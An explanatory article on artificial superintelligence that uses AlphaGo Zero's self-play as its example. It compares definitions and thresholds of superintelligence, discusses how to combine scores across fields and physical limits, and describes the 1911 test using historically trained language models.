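# Artificial superintelligence and the example of AlphaGo Zero

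## What are superintelligence and self-play, and why does a Go program come into it?

Artificial superintelligence (ASI) is a hypothetical AI system that far exceeds the best human experts in nearly all intellectual fields. The usual wording goes back to the philosopher Nick Bostrom, who in *How Long Before Superintelligence?* (1998) described an intellect "much smarter than the best human brains in practically every field", and counted social skills and wisdom among those fields as well as creativity in science. Bostrom left open whether such an intellect would be conscious and whether it would run on a digital computer, a network of computers, cultured brain tissue or something else.

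AlphaGo Zero is a program that the AI company DeepMind built in 2017 to play Go, an ancient Chinese board game, and it can do nothing else. It comes up in discussions of superintelligence because of how it became strong. It began with random moves and played millions of games against itself, without learning from human games. After three days it was beating the program that had defeated one of the world's best human players.

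An artificial general intelligence (AGI) is a system that roughly matches a human across most intellectual tasks, which is a lower bar than ASI. Genewein, Franklin and colleagues (2026), in *From AGI to ASI*, set the level at the median person, so an AGI need not be as good at chemistry as a chemist. They also expect the first AGI to be superhuman at many tasks, because current models already outdo people in many respects and fall short mainly in generality. Their bar for ASI is higher than Bostrom's because the system must outperform large groups of experts, not only the best individual.

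A narrow superhuman system is better than every human at one kind of task and unable to do most others. Examples include chess engines and AlphaFold, DeepMind's program for predicting the three-dimensional shapes of proteins. AlphaFold has produced structures for all 200 million proteins known to science, but it cannot translate a sentence. The philosopher Susan Schneider calls such systems "savant" AI, a term that *Artificial Intelligence as Strange Intelligence* also uses. The researcher Gaël Varoquaux points out that calculators have beaten people at mental arithmetic for decades, yet nobody calls a calculator superintelligent.

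Genewein and colleagues say that AlphaFold and AlphaGo are not superintelligences because each is superhuman in only one domain. Getting better at Go would not bring a program closer to ASI under this definition, which depends on how many fields a system has mastered as well as how skilled it is in each.

### Go, and why looking ahead is not enough

A beginner can learn the rules of Go in minutes. Two players, Black and White, take turns placing stones on the 361 intersections of a 19 × 19 grid. Stones never move once placed, but a player can capture and remove an opponent's stone, or a whole connected group, by occupying every empty point next to it. Each player aims to enclose territory. The game ends when both players pass, and each then counts the empty points that their stones enclose, with an adjustment for captures and a few extra points for White, who moves second.

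Chess and Go are too large for a program to play by brute force, the obvious method. It would have to try every sequence of moves to the end of the game, then pick the move that leads to a win whatever the opponent does. With about *b* legal moves per turn and *d* turns per game, there are about *b*<sup>*d*</sup> sequences to try. *Mastering the game of Go with deep neural networks and tree search* (Silver, Huang and colleagues, 2016) gives *b* ≈ 35 and *d* ≈ 80 for chess, and *b* ≈ 250 and *d* ≈ 150 for Go. That is roughly 3 × 10<sup>123</sup> sequences for chess and 5 × 10<sup>359</sup> for Go. Counting Go positions instead of sequences still leaves too many to check. Each of the board's 361 points is empty, black or white, so the upper limit is 3<sup>361</sup>, which MathWorld gives as about 1.74 × 10<sup>172</sup>, compared with roughly 10<sup>80</sup> atoms in the observable universe.

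Size is only part of the explanation, because nobody can search chess to the end either. Chess programs stop after some number of moves and score the resulting position with a formula. IBM's Deep Blue, which beat the world champion Garry Kasparov in 1997, used a formula its programmers had written by hand. This approach never got far in Go, because a stone's value depends on other stones across the board and on fights that may not resolve for dozens of moves, and no one managed to write a formula that captured this.

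### Learning to judge a position

DeepMind got round the problem with a program that learned to judge positions from data. The program used neural networks. A neural network is a long calculation that turns an input into an output using a very large number of adjustable values, called parameters. Training compares the output with a target and shifts each parameter slightly in the direction that reduces the error. One network in the 2016 work took a Go position as input, laid out like a 19 × 19 picture, and its target was the move a strong human had played there. After training on 30 million positions from an online Go server, it predicted the human's move in 57% of test positions. The best earlier result from another group was 44.4%.

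Such a network outputs a policy, which gives each possible move a probability. It might give 0.6 to a move in the corner, 0.3 to a move along the side, and divide the remaining 0.1 among all the other legal moves. A program that looks ahead can then search mostly those two moves instead of 250.

A value is a prediction of the final result from the current position. It makes the search shallower, since the program can stop partway and use the prediction instead of playing on to the end. Suppose a win counts as +1 and a loss as −1. If the player to move would win three games out of four from this position, the value is 0.75 − 0.25 = 0.5.

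Training a network to imitate people makes it better at predicting their moves, which is not quite the same as getting better at Go. Reinforcement learning (RL), which is learning by trial and error from a numerical reward, aims directly at winning. AlphaGo's reward was zero after every move until the last, then +1 for a win or −1 for a loss, so nobody had to mark individual moves as good or bad. In the 2016 version, training made the program more likely to repeat moves from games it won and less likely to repeat moves from games it lost. A single game is a poor guide because the winner also plays bad moves, but over many games, good moves appear more often in wins.

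All this takes an enormous number of games, which the system generates through self-play, by playing against itself. In 2016 Silver and colleagues took the network that imitated humans, had it play against randomly chosen earlier versions of itself, and used RL to adjust it as it played. The resulting network won more than 80% of its games against the original. Self-play also keeps the opponent at a useful level, because the opponent improves along with the learner. A novice who plays only grandmasters loses every game and gets the same reward whatever they try.

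Self-play was not a new idea. *Mastering the Game of Go without Human Knowledge*, the 2017 paper on AlphaGo Zero, lists earlier self-play programs for chess, checkers, backgammon, othello, Scrabble and poker. Most of those programs relied on hand-designed descriptions of the game. Two self-play programs for Go, NeuroGo and RLGO, had reached only a weak amateur level.

Researchers report the strength of these programs as Elo ratings, a scale on which the gap between two players predicts their results. In the standard form, a player who is *d* points ahead should score

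1 / (1 + 10<sup>−*d*/400</sup>)

of the available points. Equal ratings give 50%, a lead of 200 points about 75%, and a lead of 400 about 91%. Only the gaps mean anything, and only among players of the same game, so an Elo rating in Go carries no information about ability at anything else.

### From AlphaGo to AlphaGo Zero

The first AlphaGo learned from human games and then improved through self-play. In October 2015 it beat Fan Hui, the European champion, five games to none. No program had beaten a professional on the full-sized board without a handicap before, and people in the field had thought this was at least a decade away.

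Fan Hui was a professional of modest rank. In Seoul in March 2016, a stronger version of AlphaGo played Lee Sedol, who had won 18 international titles. AlphaGo won 4–1, losing only the fourth game. Over 200 million people watched the match, according to *From games to biology and beyond* (Hassabis, 2026), a retrospective by DeepMind co-founder Demis Hassabis. People remember the match for Move 37 of the second game, which professional commentators at first took for a mistake. About a hundred moves later, the stone was in exactly the right place for AlphaGo to win.

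AlphaGo Master, the next version, won all 60 of its online games against leading professionals around the start of 2017. In May of that year it beat Ke Jie, then the top-ranked player in the world, 3–0. By then, the best human players could no longer compete with the best Go programs. All of these programs, including Master, had begun their training on human games.

DeepMind announced AlphaGo Zero on 18 October 2017. Silver and Hassabis (2017) wrote in *AlphaGo Zero* that the program "becomes its own teacher". It started with random parameters and the rules of Go, and learned by playing itself, searching through possible continuations to find better moves than its network alone would have chosen. The motive was partly practical, because expert data is often expensive, unreliable or unavailable. Silver and colleagues added in the 2017 paper that even good data may put a "ceiling" on a system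 that learns from it.

After 36 hours of training, AlphaGo Zero was stronger than the version that had beaten Lee Sedol, which DeepMind had trained over several months. After 72 hours, the two played 100 games under the same time limits as the Lee Sedol match, and AlphaGo Zero won all 100. A larger version of AlphaGo Zero, trained for 40 days, beat AlphaGo Master by 89 games to 11.

### The argument from AlphaGo Zero to superintelligence

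In Scientific American's *Are We Seeing the First Steps Toward AI Superintelligence?*, Deni Ellis Béchard asks, roughly, how anyone can think superintelligence is close when the AI in daily use drafts emails and fills in spreadsheets. Béchard starts with the statistician I. J. Good, who suggested in 1965 that a sufficiently capable machine could redesign itself again and again in an "intelligence explosion". For readers who find this far-fetched, Béchard gives the example of the Go program AlphaGo Zero, which played itself millions of times and made an improvement in days that would have taken a human a lifetime.

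Put more generally, the thought is that one machine passed all human skill in days by teaching itself, so a broader machine might do the same in many fields. Béchard does not take the inference apart, but it needs four claims:

1. A machine can exceed the best human skill in a demanding intellectual field.
2. It can get there without human examples.
3. It can get there quickly, in days or weeks.
4. The method that achieved this in Go also works in most other intellectual fields.

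For Go itself, the 2017 results leave little room for dispute that AlphaGo Zero became highly skilled, learned without human examples and did so quickly. In its three-day run, it played 4.9 million games against itself, with about 0.4 seconds of thinking per move. A person who played ten games every day would need more than 1,300 years to play as many. AlphaGo Zero needed only a few days despite needing so many games because a computer can play Go very quickly. Learning this way would be impractical if each trial took a week in a laboratory.

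AlphaGo Zero alone cannot support the claim about other fields, and the evidence for it is mixed. DeepMind soon extended the method to AlphaZero, which learned Go, chess and shogi (Japanese chess) from the rules alone and beat the best specialised chess programs of its day. Hassabis traces AlphaProof back to this work. AlphaProof proves mathematical statements by combining a language model with AlphaZero's learning and search. He also regards AlphaGo's search and planning techniques as one of the ingredients of a future AGI. But he calls DeepMind's scientific models "highly specialized", and thinks that a system capable of real invention would have to come up with a game as deep and elegant as Go, not just a new move.

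In 2017 Silver and Hassabis limited their hopes to "other structured problems", such as protein folding or the search for new materials. The computer scientist Oren Etzioni told Scientific American that year that the approach would fail on ill-structured problems like understanding language or controlling robots, where the range of possible situations is more complex and there is no clear objective function (the quantity that a system tries to maximise). Language models have since become very good with language, but by a different method from the one Etzioni was discussing. Their training began with more human text than anyone could read in a lifetime, whereas AlphaGo Zero's training used no human games.

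In the Scientific American article, Béchard does not claim that the step to other fields has happened. Béchard writes that current systems can write and revise software but still depend on people to set the goals, design the experiments and decide which changes count as progress. AlphaGo Zero didn't need people to judge its progress, because the rules of Go determine who has won.

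## How far above human experts, and in how many fields, must a superintelligence be?

"Far exceeds" and "nearly all fields" are vague, and people who have tried to define them more precisely since the 1960s have set quite different thresholds.

I. J. Good wrote in 1965 of an "ultraintelligent machine" that could "far surpass all the intellectual activities of any man however clever". Eliezer Yudkowsky (2016), in *Superintelligent*, quotes Good's definition and treats his term as an early name for the same concept. The definition is strict, because a machine would fail it if anyone were still better at even one intellectual activity. The word "all" matters to Good's argument for an intelligence explosion because designing machines is also an intellectual activity.

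Bostrom's 2014 book *Superintelligence* loosened this by allowing a few gaps. It requires a mind that "greatly exceeds" human cognitive performance in "virtually all domains of interest", a definition that *Stop treating 'AGI' as the north-star goal of AI research* (2025) reprints alongside rival ones. Bostrom also described three forms such an intellect could take, which *Superintelligence 5*, a reading guide to the book, summarises. A speed superintelligence does what a human mind does, but much faster. A collective superintelligence consists of many smaller intellects and improves when it gains members or organises them better. It suits work that splits easily into parts, such as checking a million contracts, better than work that doesn't, such as choosing the next move in a game of Go. A quality superintelligence can do intellectual work that people in practice cannot do, however long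 they take.

Yudkowsky grades performance one domain at a time, on a scale with five steps:

- subhuman: worse than most humans
- par-human: about as good as most humans, better in some places and worse in others
- weakly superhuman: better than all humans most of the time, and better than most humans all of the time
- strongly superhuman: better than all humans by a significant margin
- optimal: impossible to improve on

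The AlphaGo that lost one of its five games against Lee Sedol closely fits the description "weakly superhuman". AlphaGo Zero, which beat that program 100–0, was strongly superhuman at Go. For Yudkowsky, a superintelligence must be strongly superhuman or optimal in every cognitive domain. "Optimal" is included because performance on some tasks has an upper limit. For example, even a superintelligence could only draw with a careful adult at noughts and crosses.

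*Levels of AGI for Operationalizing Progress on the Path to AGI* (Morris, Sohl-Dickstein and colleagues, 2023) classifies AI systems by level of skill and, separately, by whether they are narrow or general. "Emerging" means equal to or somewhat better than an unskilled person. "Competent" starts at the 50th percentile of adults who have the skill, "Expert" at the 90th and "Virtuoso" at the 99th. "Superhuman" means better than all humans, and the paper defines a general system at that level as artificial superintelligence (ASI).

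The table's two columns make it easy to say what AlphaGo Zero lacks, but its placement of the Go programs is rough. Morris and colleagues, who call their placements approximate, list AlphaGo under "Virtuoso Narrow AI", citing both the 2016 and the 2017 paper, and list AlphaZero and AlphaFold as "Superhuman". By the table's definitions, AlphaGo Zero belongs with AlphaZero.

### One expert or ten thousand

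These definitions mostly compare the machine with individuals, but Genewein and colleagues compare it with organisations. Their ASI reliably outperforms tens of thousands of well-coordinated experts who spend ten years on a single problem with the technology of 2010, and it needs perhaps a tenth of the time or less. They liken the group to an entire specialised research field or a large corporation. With 20,000 experts, the system would have to outdo 200,000 person-years of work within a year.

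The date keeps the standard fixed. People become more capable as their tools improve, and with good enough tools they could pass any such test by building an ASI and asking it for the answer. Genewein and colleagues assume that people could not build one in ten years with 2010 technology. They also consider a stricter definition, in which a system counts as an ASI once adding a large group of humans to it makes virtually no difference to the results. They drop it, partly because people with access to AI might still improve the results until the system is far above human level.

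Calling a system superintelligent implies different abilities depending on whether it must outperform individuals or groups. No single engineer can design a modern processor, yet companies do it every year. A system could therefore outperform every individual engineer and still do nothing that organisations cannot already do. *Keep the Future Human* (2023) uses the same threshold as Genewein and colleagues, with full AGI matching the most capable people and superintelligence performing feats that no group of humans can. Software may not stay between these two thresholds for long, because a system at the level of one top expert can run as a million copies, and Genewein and colleagues allow a single ASI to consist of millions of instances. They classify a system that is only expert-level in all fields as between AGI and ASI.

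Nobody can run the comparison that the collective bar requires, because there is no record of 20,000 coordinated experts spending a decade on one problem of the tester's choosing. Any verdict would rest on guesses about what they would have achieved.

### A formula without people in it

Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter, who are both among Genewein's co-authors, had earlier looked for a definition that does not mention humans. Legg and Hutter (2007), in *Universal Intelligence*, start from the idea that intelligence is an agent's general ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments. They turn it into a score:

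Υ(*π*) = Σ<sub>*μ* ∈ *E*</sub> 2<sup>−*K*(*μ*)</sup> · *V*<sub>*μ*</sub><sup>*π*</sup>

- *π* is the agent, meaning anything that receives observations and rewards and chooses actions.
- *μ* is an environment, meaning whatever responds to those actions. A game of Go against a particular opponent is one environment.
- *E* is the set of all environments that a computer program can describe and whose total reward never exceeds 1.
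- *V*<sub>*μ*</sub><sup>*π*</sup> is the total reward that the agent can expect to collect in that environment.
- *K*(*μ*) is the environment's Kolmogorov complexity, the length in bits of the shortest program that describes it.
- Σ adds up the results for every environment in *E*, and Υ (upsilon) is the agent's score.

The weight 2<sup>−*K*(*μ*)</sup> halves with each extra bit in the environment's description. It is 1/1,024 for a 10-bit description and about one in a million for a 20-bit one. An agent that expects a reward of 0.9 in the first environment and 0.5 in the second gains about 0.00088 from the pair, nearly all of it from the simpler one.

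Some such weighting is unavoidable, because infinitely many environments cannot all count equally in a finite sum. Legg and Hutter give simple ones more weight because of Occam's razor, the principle that the simplest explanation that fits the evidence should be preferred. Most people asked to continue the sequence 2, 4, 6, 8 say 10. The formula 2*k*<sup>4</sup> − 20*k*<sup>3</sup> + 70*k*<sup>2</sup> − 98*k* + 48 also produces those four numbers, but its fifth is 58. An agent that prefers 10 will do better on average across environments weighted towards simple patterns.

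Specialized programs score badly on Legg and Hutter's measure of intelligence. Deep Blue gets a high reward in the environment "chess", but that environment has a tiny weight because chess takes many bits to describe, and Deep Blue gets little reward anywhere else. Legg and Hutter rank it below a crude program that keeps a table of which action has brought the most reward after each observation and usually repeats that action. A trained AlphaGo Zero would score no better than Deep Blue.

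The score makes intelligence a continuum, since any extra reward in any environment raises the score a little and the formula marks no point where an agent becomes "super". Genewein and colleagues therefore set no exact thresholds for AGI and ASI, and require only that the two lie far apart on the scale. A theoretical agent named AIXI has the highest possible score. It considers every computable environment that fits its observations so far, gives simpler ones more weight, and chooses the course of action with the highest weighted average reward across them. Other agents can earn more reward in particular environments, but none can achieve a higher weighted average across all of them.

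Nobody can calculate an agent's score, let alone build AIXI. The calculation requires *K*(*μ*), the length of the shortest program that describes the environment. Finding a program that works shows only that *K*(*μ*) is no larger than that program's length. Ruling out every shorter program would mean running each one to see what it produces, but some would run forever, and no general method can identify which. This is the halting problem, and *Measuring Intelligence through Games* (2011) gives it as the reason the measure is incomputable.

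A second difficulty is that program length depends on the programming language, or in Legg and Hutter's terms, the reference machine. If translating between two machines takes a 100-bit program, an environment's weight can differ between them by a factor of up to 2<sup>100</sup>. Legg and Hutter concede that changing the machine can reverse the ranking of two agents. They expect the effect to be small for highly intelligent agents and simple machines, but offer no proof.

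### Four choices

The definitions differ on which humans the system must beat, at which tasks, and by what margin, and on how to combine results from separate fields into an overall judgment.

| Definition | Which humans | Which tasks | What margin | How fields combine |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Good | the cleverest person | all intellectual activities | "far surpass" | every one must pass |
| Bostrom (2014) | humans, otherwise unspecified | domains of interest | "greatly exceeds" | virtually all must pass |
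| Yudkowsky | all humans | all cognitive domains | significant, or optimal play | every one must pass |
| Morris and colleagues | every individual | a wide range of non-physical tasks, including learning new ones | any | most must pass |
| Genewein and colleagues | tens of thousands of coordinated experts | tasks of human interest and activity | clearly better, and about ten times faster | virtually all must pass |
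| Legg and Hutter | none | all computable environments | none, the score is continuous | weighted sum |

The choice of tasks is the least settled question. Morris and colleagues don't list the tasks or set the share a system must pass. They expect that share to be very high but below 100%, since people's abilities are uneven too and they still count as generally intelligent. *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (2026), a Google DeepMind follow-up, proposes a taxonomy of human cognitive abilities as a basis for testing. According to *Defining AI Agents* (2026), Atoosa Kasirzadeh and Iason Gabriel object that the Morris table has only two options for generality, "narrow" and "general". Their own scale, in *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance* (2025), has five degrees. That would help classify a program like AlphaZero, which plays three games and so is broader than AlphaGo Zero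 but hardly general.

A list of human tasks may also leave out some of what a superintelligence could do. Morris and colleagues point out that a superhuman system might do things that no person does, such as decoding thoughts from brain signals or communicating with animals.

### A high average with a hole in it

Whether a system counts as a superintelligence can depend on how its results in different fields are combined. Consider an invented system scored in five fields, where 100 is the level of the best human expert in each field and "far exceeds" means at least 150. The system scores 300 in mathematics, 250 in programming, 200 in biology, 160 in law and 40 in musical composition.

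The ordinary average is (300 + 250 + 200 + 160 + 40) / 5 = 190, so the system passes comfortably by that measure. Its lowest score is 40, far below the best composers, so it fails under Good's rule and Yudkowsky's. Under a rule that counts passes, it gets four out of five. Whether 80% counts as "most" or "virtually all" depends on a threshold that nobody has specified.

Between the average and the minimum there is a whole family of compromises. Fourati (2025), in *A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI*, uses the generalised mean of *n* scores *s*<sub>1</sub> to *s*<sub>*n*</sub>:

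*M*<sub>*p*</sub> = ( (*s*<sub>1</sub><sup>*p*</sup> + … + *s*<sub>*n*</sub><sup>*p*</sup>) / *n* )<sup>1/*p*</sup>

The number *p* controls how far strength in one field can make up for weakness in another. The formula gives the ordinary average at *p* = 1, the geometric mean as *p* approaches 0, and the harmonic mean at *p* = −1. As *p* falls towards minus infinity, only the weakest field counts.

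| Rule | Result | At least 150? |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary average | 190 | yes |
| Geometric mean | 157 | yes, barely |
| Harmonic mean | 115 | no |
| Weakest field | 40 | no |

Which kind of progress counts most also depends on the rule. If the system's mathematics score rises from 300 to 1,000, the average rises to 330 but the harmonic mean only to 121. If its composition score rises from 40 to 150 instead, the average reaches only 212, but the harmonic mean reaches 198 and the system passes under every rule in the table.

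This has already made a difference in practice, at the lower bar of AGI. *A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025) tests ten abilities, such as mathematics, working memory and visual processing, against a well-educated adult and gives each a weight of 10%. Using its domain scores for OpenAI's GPT-5, Fourati gets an ordinary average of 58%, a geometric mean of 16% and a harmonic mean of 0%. The last two are so low because GPT-5 scored zero for storing new long-term memories. The 16% is somewhat arbitrary, because a single zero makes a geometric mean zero, so Fourati replaces it with one millionth. A replacement a million times smaller would have given about 4%.

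Fourati favours averaging the results between *p* = −1 and *p* = 1, arguing that the ordinary average hides failures and the minimum ignores all progress outside the weakest field. Chojecki (2025), in *An Operational Kardashev-Style Scale for Autonomous AI*, chooses a weighted geometric mean for a similar reason. *Exploring the Constraints on Artificial General Intelligence* (2022) gives a different kind of rule, under which a superhuman system must beat people at one game at least, never lose to them at any, and never play in a way that experts judge below average. The invented system fails because of its music. But a system that tied with people in four fields and beat them in the fifth could pass, which seems far too easy a test for superintelligence.

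Unlike the pass-counting rules, all the averages need scores in common units. A program can be better than every composer, but it is hard to say what being 1.5 times as good would mean, or whether that lead is worth as much as the same lead in biology. Counting passes needs only a judgement about who is better in each field, and it is closer to the intended meaning of superintelligence, which has "nearly all fields" in its definition.

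### Is generality the wrong target?

In *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence*, Goldfeder, Wyder and colleagues (2026), including the neural network pioneer Yann LeCun, argue that the field should stop aiming at generality. They argue that humans seem general to themselves because they cannot perceive their own blind spots. Magnus Carlsen, the best human chess player, is bad at chess by the standard of ordinary chess programs. If human ability is a collection of specialised skills that evolution happened to favour, then "general" is the wrong word for a machine that matches it.

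Goldfeder and colleagues then argue that real generality is out of reach. The "No Free Lunch" theorem states that no single learning algorithm is the best for every problem. Resources are also finite, so a system that spreads its effort over endless tasks has almost nothing left for each. Training a network on several tasks at once can also make it worse at some of them, when the tasks require conflicting changes to its parameters. AlphaFold succeeded by concentrating on protein folding, and they would not expect a system that also folds laundry to match it.

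Their alternative is Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence (SAI), a system that can adapt to exceed humans at any task humans can do, and to do useful tasks that humans can't. They would measure progress by how quickly the system learns new skills. They argue that a checklist of abilities would never be complete, whereas a tester can measure learning time.

Goldfeder and colleagues report Demis Hassabis's objection that LeCun was confusing general intelligence with universal intelligence. On this view, a brain is general because it could learn anything computable given enough time, memory and data. Elon Musk agreed with Hassabis. Goldfeder and colleagues answer that nobody has enough time, memory or data, and that under real limits people can handle only a tiny fraction of all possible problems. That is a fair answer about people, but it is a weaker objection to a general measure, for several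 reasons.

No Free Lunch is a weaker obstacle than it sounds, because the theorem treats all possible problems as equally likely, including the vast majority that have no pattern to learn. Legg and Hutter's score instead favours environments with short descriptions, and under that weighting some agents are better than others. *Human ≠ AGI* (2020) quotes the AI researcher François Chollet making a related distinction between any task that could be tackled within our universe and the "any task at all" of the theorem.

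A general measure can also favor fast learning. An agent that needs a thousand attempts to learn how an environment works misses reward it could have earned during those attempts, so a quick learner gets a higher Υ. Legg and Hutter say that their measure tests how quickly an agent learns from past data, although it doesn't account for how much computing power the agent uses. Morris and colleagues treat the ability to learn new skills as a precondition for generality.

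Legg and Hutter respond to the complaint that nobody can compute the score by comparing intelligence with randomness. Mathematicians define a random sequence as one with no pattern that would allow a shorter description. Nobody can check a sequence for every possible pattern, so in practice people run a set of statistical tests, even though a sequence with a hidden pattern might pass them all. For intelligence, Legg and Hutter suggest testing an agent in environments made from randomly generated programs and weighting its results by program length. *An Approximation of the Universal Intelligence Measure* (2011) pursues that approach and agrees that the original formula is unsuitable for evaluating real agents directly.

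SAI involves the same hard choices. A system that adapts to exceed humans at "any task humans can do" must be able to learn as wide a range of tasks as Good's machine can already do. Learning speed means little until someone specifies the tasks and the level to reach, and Goldfeder and colleagues deliberately leave open which tasks have "utility".

The argument about resources still holds. Genewein and colleagues accept that a specialised method may well beat a more general one on a limited set of benchmarks. The two sides are closer than they look, though, because a general system could produce specialists as needed, and Goldfeder and colleagues expect to combine specialists into larger systems. They disagree about whether the combination deserves to be called one intelligence. The dispute also affects how to evaluate AlphaGo Zero. A test of skill would apply to the trained program, which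 plays only Go, but a test of adaptation would apply to the learning method, and AlphaZero used a very similar one for chess and shogi as well.

### What computers can do that brains cannot

Genewein and colleagues think AI is unlikely to level off near human ability, at least when many systems work together. Their reasons concern hardware more than cleverness, and each becomes stronger as computing power increases.

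A program's most important advantage over a human expert is that it can be copied. Its code and memory are data, so a copy starts with everything the original has learned, whereas a human expert takes decades to train and cannot pass on that expertise intact. An organisation could train one specialist program, run thousands of copies while there is demand, and then pause or store them. It could also move the program to a faster computer.

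Current language models can take in several books in seconds, and more hardware lets a system think faster or follow more lines of thought at once. At 100 times human speed, the baseline in *Keep the Future Human*, a system would do ten years of human thinking in about five weeks. A system's working memory can also be far larger than a person's, and existing models have memorised large parts of the internet.

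Copies of a neural network can share experience directly, by exchanging raw recordings of what happened to them or by averaging the parameter changes that each has computed from its own experience. People have to compress what they know into words, which others must then interpret. AlphaGo Zero's training already worked somewhat like this kind of direct sharing. The program played 4.9 million games in three days. At 0.4 seconds a move, a game of 150 moves takes a minute, so playing one game at a time would have produced only about 4,300. More than a thousand games were therefore in progress at a time, all training the same network.

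Digital hardware also has drawbacks. Brains may use less energy, because analogue computation could in principle be more efficient. Genewein and colleagues also cite Neil Lawrence's argument that slow communication is useful to humans because it forces them to build compact models of the world and of one another. A machine that can transmit everything may never need such abstractions and so may not form them. Genewein and colleagues reply that training on human data seems to pass on at least some of these abstractions, though they are unsure whether that is enough.

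### Why superintelligence would not be all-powerful

Even a superintelligence would face the limits that apply to everyone, some of which come from physics. A signal at the speed of light takes about 67 milliseconds to travel halfway round the Earth, which is a long time for a fast computer, so a system spread over several continents could not act as a single mind without delays. Erasing information takes a minimum amount of energy, and a finite space can hold only a finite amount of information.

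Other limits come from the world outside the computer. A drug trial that has to follow patients for six months can't be sped up, and for a system running at 100 times human speed, the wait would be like fifty years. A good simulation can replace some experiments, but weather, living bodies and economies are hard to simulate precisely enough. Factories take time to build and need materials and energy. Measurements have finite precision, so some things will stay unpredictable even to a superintelligence.

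Mathematics also limits what a superintelligence could do. It could not solve the halting problem any more than a person could, and some problems need more computation than any machine could perform. However, these limits often concern exact answers in the worst case, and a good approximation may be enough. AlphaGo Zero surpassed the best human Go players without searching every sequence of moves, which no computer will ever do.

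Yudkowsky warns against taking too much comfort from such limits, since a supernova is not infinitely hot either. A superintelligence might be unable to state the exact number of hydrogen atoms in the Sun, but in Yudkowsky's account it would not make an error that a person could predict, such as guessing 10% too low because hydrogen atoms are light. Similarly, if a person can think of a better way to reach the system's goal, the system has probably already thought of that way or a better one. This demanding standard compares the system with people rather than with perfection. Genewein and colleagues acknowledge that their list of limits does not settle whether an ASI could "cure" ageing or simulate a full human brain.

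## What would count as outperforming von Neumann or Bach?

John von Neumann and Johann Sebastian Bach both belong among "the best human experts", for very different reasons. Von Neumann (1903–1957) was a Hungarian-American mathematician who changed several fields, while Bach (1685–1750) was a German composer and organist who spent his life in music.

In 1928 von Neumann proved the minimax theorem, the founding result of game theory. It shows that in a two-player game where one side's gain is the other's loss, each side has a strategy that guarantees a certain average result whatever the opponent does. In 1932 he gave quantum theory a rigorous basis by describing the states of a physical system as vectors in a Hilbert space, a kind of space that can have infinitely many dimensions. His 1945 report on a planned computer, the EDVAC, described a machine that keeps its program in the same memory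 as its data, as nearly all computers now do. He shares credit for that design with the engineers J. Presper Eckert and John Mauchly.

More than a thousand of Bach's works survive. *The Well-Tempered Clavier* alone contains two preludes and two fugues in each of the 24 major and minor keys. In a fugue, several voices take up the same theme one after another and then continue as independent melodies that must also fit together as chords. A computer can check some of the rules, such as the ban on two voices moving in parallel fifths, but many student exercises obey every rule and are still dull.

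A trained reader can check von Neumann's proof of the minimax theorem, but nobody can prove that a fugue is great, and expert opinion of Bach has changed considerably. When Leipzig needed a new director of church music in 1723, the town council turned to Bach only after failing to get Georg Philipp Telemann and Christoph Graupner. In 1737 the critic Johann Adolf Scheibe complained that Bach's music was overloaded and unnatural. Bach became widely famous long after his death, helped by Felix Mendelssohn's 1829 revival of the *St Matthew Passion*.

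Evaluating von Neumann's work took judgement too, because checking a proof is easier than checking that it proves what people care about. In his 1932 book, he argued that no deeper theory could remove the randomness from quantum mechanics. The derivation was sound, but it rested on an assumption that such a theory need not satisfy. Grete Hermann objected to the assumption in 1935, but most physicists took no notice until John Bell made a similar point in 1966.

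### What a fair comparison needs

AlphaGo and Lee Sedol played each other at Go, which allowed a direct comparison. Von Neumann and Bach are dead, so comparing an AI with them requires some other shared task. In mathematics, an old open problem works fairly well, because many strong mathematicians have tried to solve it and the record of their attempts is public. The comparison also depends on the resources used. If ten thousand programs solve a problem in a few days, that is evidence of what a large organisation of machines can do, and perhaps weaker evidence of what any one of them can do.

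The comparison also needs a way to rank work that is better than anything people can produce. The rules of Go provide one, since a beginner can count the territory after a game that no human could have played. Proof checkers such as Lean play a similar role in mathematics. A mathematician writes the theorem and its proof in a formal language, and the program accepts the proof only if every step follows from earlier ones, regardless of how the proof was found. People must still check that the formal statement means what they intended.

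Music has no equivalent. Listeners can rank two pieces only if they can hear a relevant difference between them. If both pieces are too good for listeners to tell which is better, their votes will split about evenly or follow something else, such as familiarity.

Finally, a fair comparison must allow for what was already known. A physics student can now derive in an afternoon results that took Einstein years, because textbooks show the steps, and language models are trained on those textbooks too.

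### The 1911 test

To remove that advantage, Demis Hassabis has proposed training a system only on material from 1911 or earlier and checking whether it arrives at general relativity, which Einstein completed in 1915. According to The Asia Business Daily's *DeepMind CEO*, Hassabis would regard a system that passed as an AGI. This standard is much higher than the one Genewein and colleagues use, the median person, since almost everyone alive would fail the test. But it is lower than ASI, because a pass would equal one person's best work in one field.

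The choice of year helps the machine. By 1911 Einstein had published special relativity and the equivalence principle, the idea that a person in a closed lift cannot tell gravity from acceleration. He had also argued that gravity bends light. The mathematics of curved spaces already existed. The remaining steps were to see that gravity could be the curvature of space and time, and to find equations relating that curvature to matter.

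The model has to learn from old text from the start, because telling a current model to forget everything after 1911 is not enough. *Time Machine Experiments* (2026) warns that such prompts do not reliably remove later knowledge, especially when that knowledge is only causally connected to the question. Several groups have tried training models on old text.

One of the largest attempts is talkie. *Introducing talkie* (Levine, Duvenaud and Radford, 2026) describes a model with 13 billion parameters, trained on 260 billion tokens (words or pieces of words) of English text from before 1931. The team filtered the text for anachronisms but missed some, in wrongly dated documents or modern introductions to old books. As a result, the finished model can give some details of the Second World War and the division of Germany. Such leaks are a serious problem for a test of discovery, since one stray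 paragraph about curved spacetime could give away the answer.

Researchers look for leaks by measuring how much a text surprises the model. If the model gives a text of *n* bytes the probability *P*, its surprise in bits per byte is

−log<sub>2</sub>(*P*) / *n*

so a 100-byte sentence with probability 2<sup>−100</sup> scores exactly 1, and a less expected sentence scores higher. Descriptions of events after the cutoff should surprise the model more than descriptions of earlier events. *A Language Model from 1913* (2026) applies this measure to 2,344 events between 1700 and 2025, and adds a recall test in which a correct answer about a later event is a sign of leakage. Surprise does start to rise around each model's cutoff. An average can still hide a few leaked facts, though, and general relativity is only a few facts.

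Old text is also poor training material. Levine and colleagues found that a model trained on conventional machine transcriptions of old pages learned only 30% as efficiently as one trained on human transcriptions. Simple cleaning of the machine transcriptions raised that to about 70%. Newer transcription systems make fewer errors but sometimes insert modern facts.

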